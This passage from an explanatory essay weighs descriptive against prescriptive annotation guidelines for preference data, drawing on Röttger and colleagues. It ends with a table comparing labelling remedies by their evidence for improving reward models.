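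Röttger and colleagues reply to the objection by distinguishing two purposes of labelling. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to use their own judgment, in order to survey what they believe. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Neither is better in general. A researcher studying how people differ on what makes a good answer needs descriptive labels, while a company training a model to follow its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

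A bare labelling question usually falls between the two. It lets annotators apply their own standards, as a descriptive survey would, but developers then combine the answers into one label as if they had all applied the same rule. Röttger and colleagues argue that such datasets neither represent people's different views nor consistently encode one of them. On this view, a bare question doesn't preserve the annotators' authority, because the reward model still ends up with some mixture of weights that nobody chose or can inspect.

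Written guidelines at least show which standard was chosen, so other people can challenge it. They also make disagreement between annotators easier to act on. Under a prescriptive approach, disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work, whereas under a descriptive approach it could be an error or a legitimate difference of opinion.

This is a good reply, but it only works if people outside the company can read the guidelines, and most developers don't publish them. Guidelines also can't cover everything. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of them, and that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Whoever writes the guidelines may also overlook minority views. The descriptive approach is also difficult, because representing a population's views on each item can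 take dozens or hundreds of people. One dataset they cite has labels from 641 annotators but covers only 15 items.

A developer could combine the two approaches. A descriptive survey with few pairs and many respondents, all of whom have wine on their carpets, could show how such users trade speed against completeness. The developer could write those weights into the guidelines and have a few annotators apply them to thousands of pairs. New choices from the same kind of users would then show whether labels made with these guidelines predict what users want better than labels made without them.

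### Which remedies improve the reward model?

Few studies follow a change in labelling all the way to the reward model. The table separates those results from gains in agreement.

| Remedy | Fault it treats | Main cost or risk | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the user and purpose | Different readings of the prompt | The description may be wrong | Improves reward models that take it as input, mostly in tests with AI-written contexts |
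| Judging qualities separately | Weight shift | More labels, and someone still has to combine them | Raises agreement; better language models, but with a different training method |
| Ranking the criteria | Weight shift | A trivial lead on the top criterion can decide | Makes AI judges' labels stable; untested on reward models |
| Allowing ties | No preference | Annotators may avoid hard choices | Mixed results for reward models, with simulated labels |
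| Recording strength | Treating slight and strong preferences alike | "Much" needs a shared standard | Improves reward models, with human and simulated labels |
| Sharing reference answers | Differences in knowledge | The reference can become a comparison class | Untested on reward models |
| Discussing each item | Missed errors, different readings | Two people's time, and persuasion | Raises agreement |
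| Writing reasons | Inattention | Annotators' time | Worse reward models when they train on the reasons; effect on annotators untested |
| Repeating items | None, but it measures inconsistency | Many extra labels | Untested as a remedy, though filtering by score gap improves reward models |

No one has tested whether naming a comparison class, such as "compared with a professional cleaner's advice", even makes annotators agree more. To directly test any question that specifies a standard, researchers could randomly assign annotators to that question or to the same question without the standard, train a reward model on each set of labels, and compare how well the two models predict real users' choices. The two sets should cost the same to collect rather than contain the same number of labels, because annotators will need longer to answer the question that specifies a standard.
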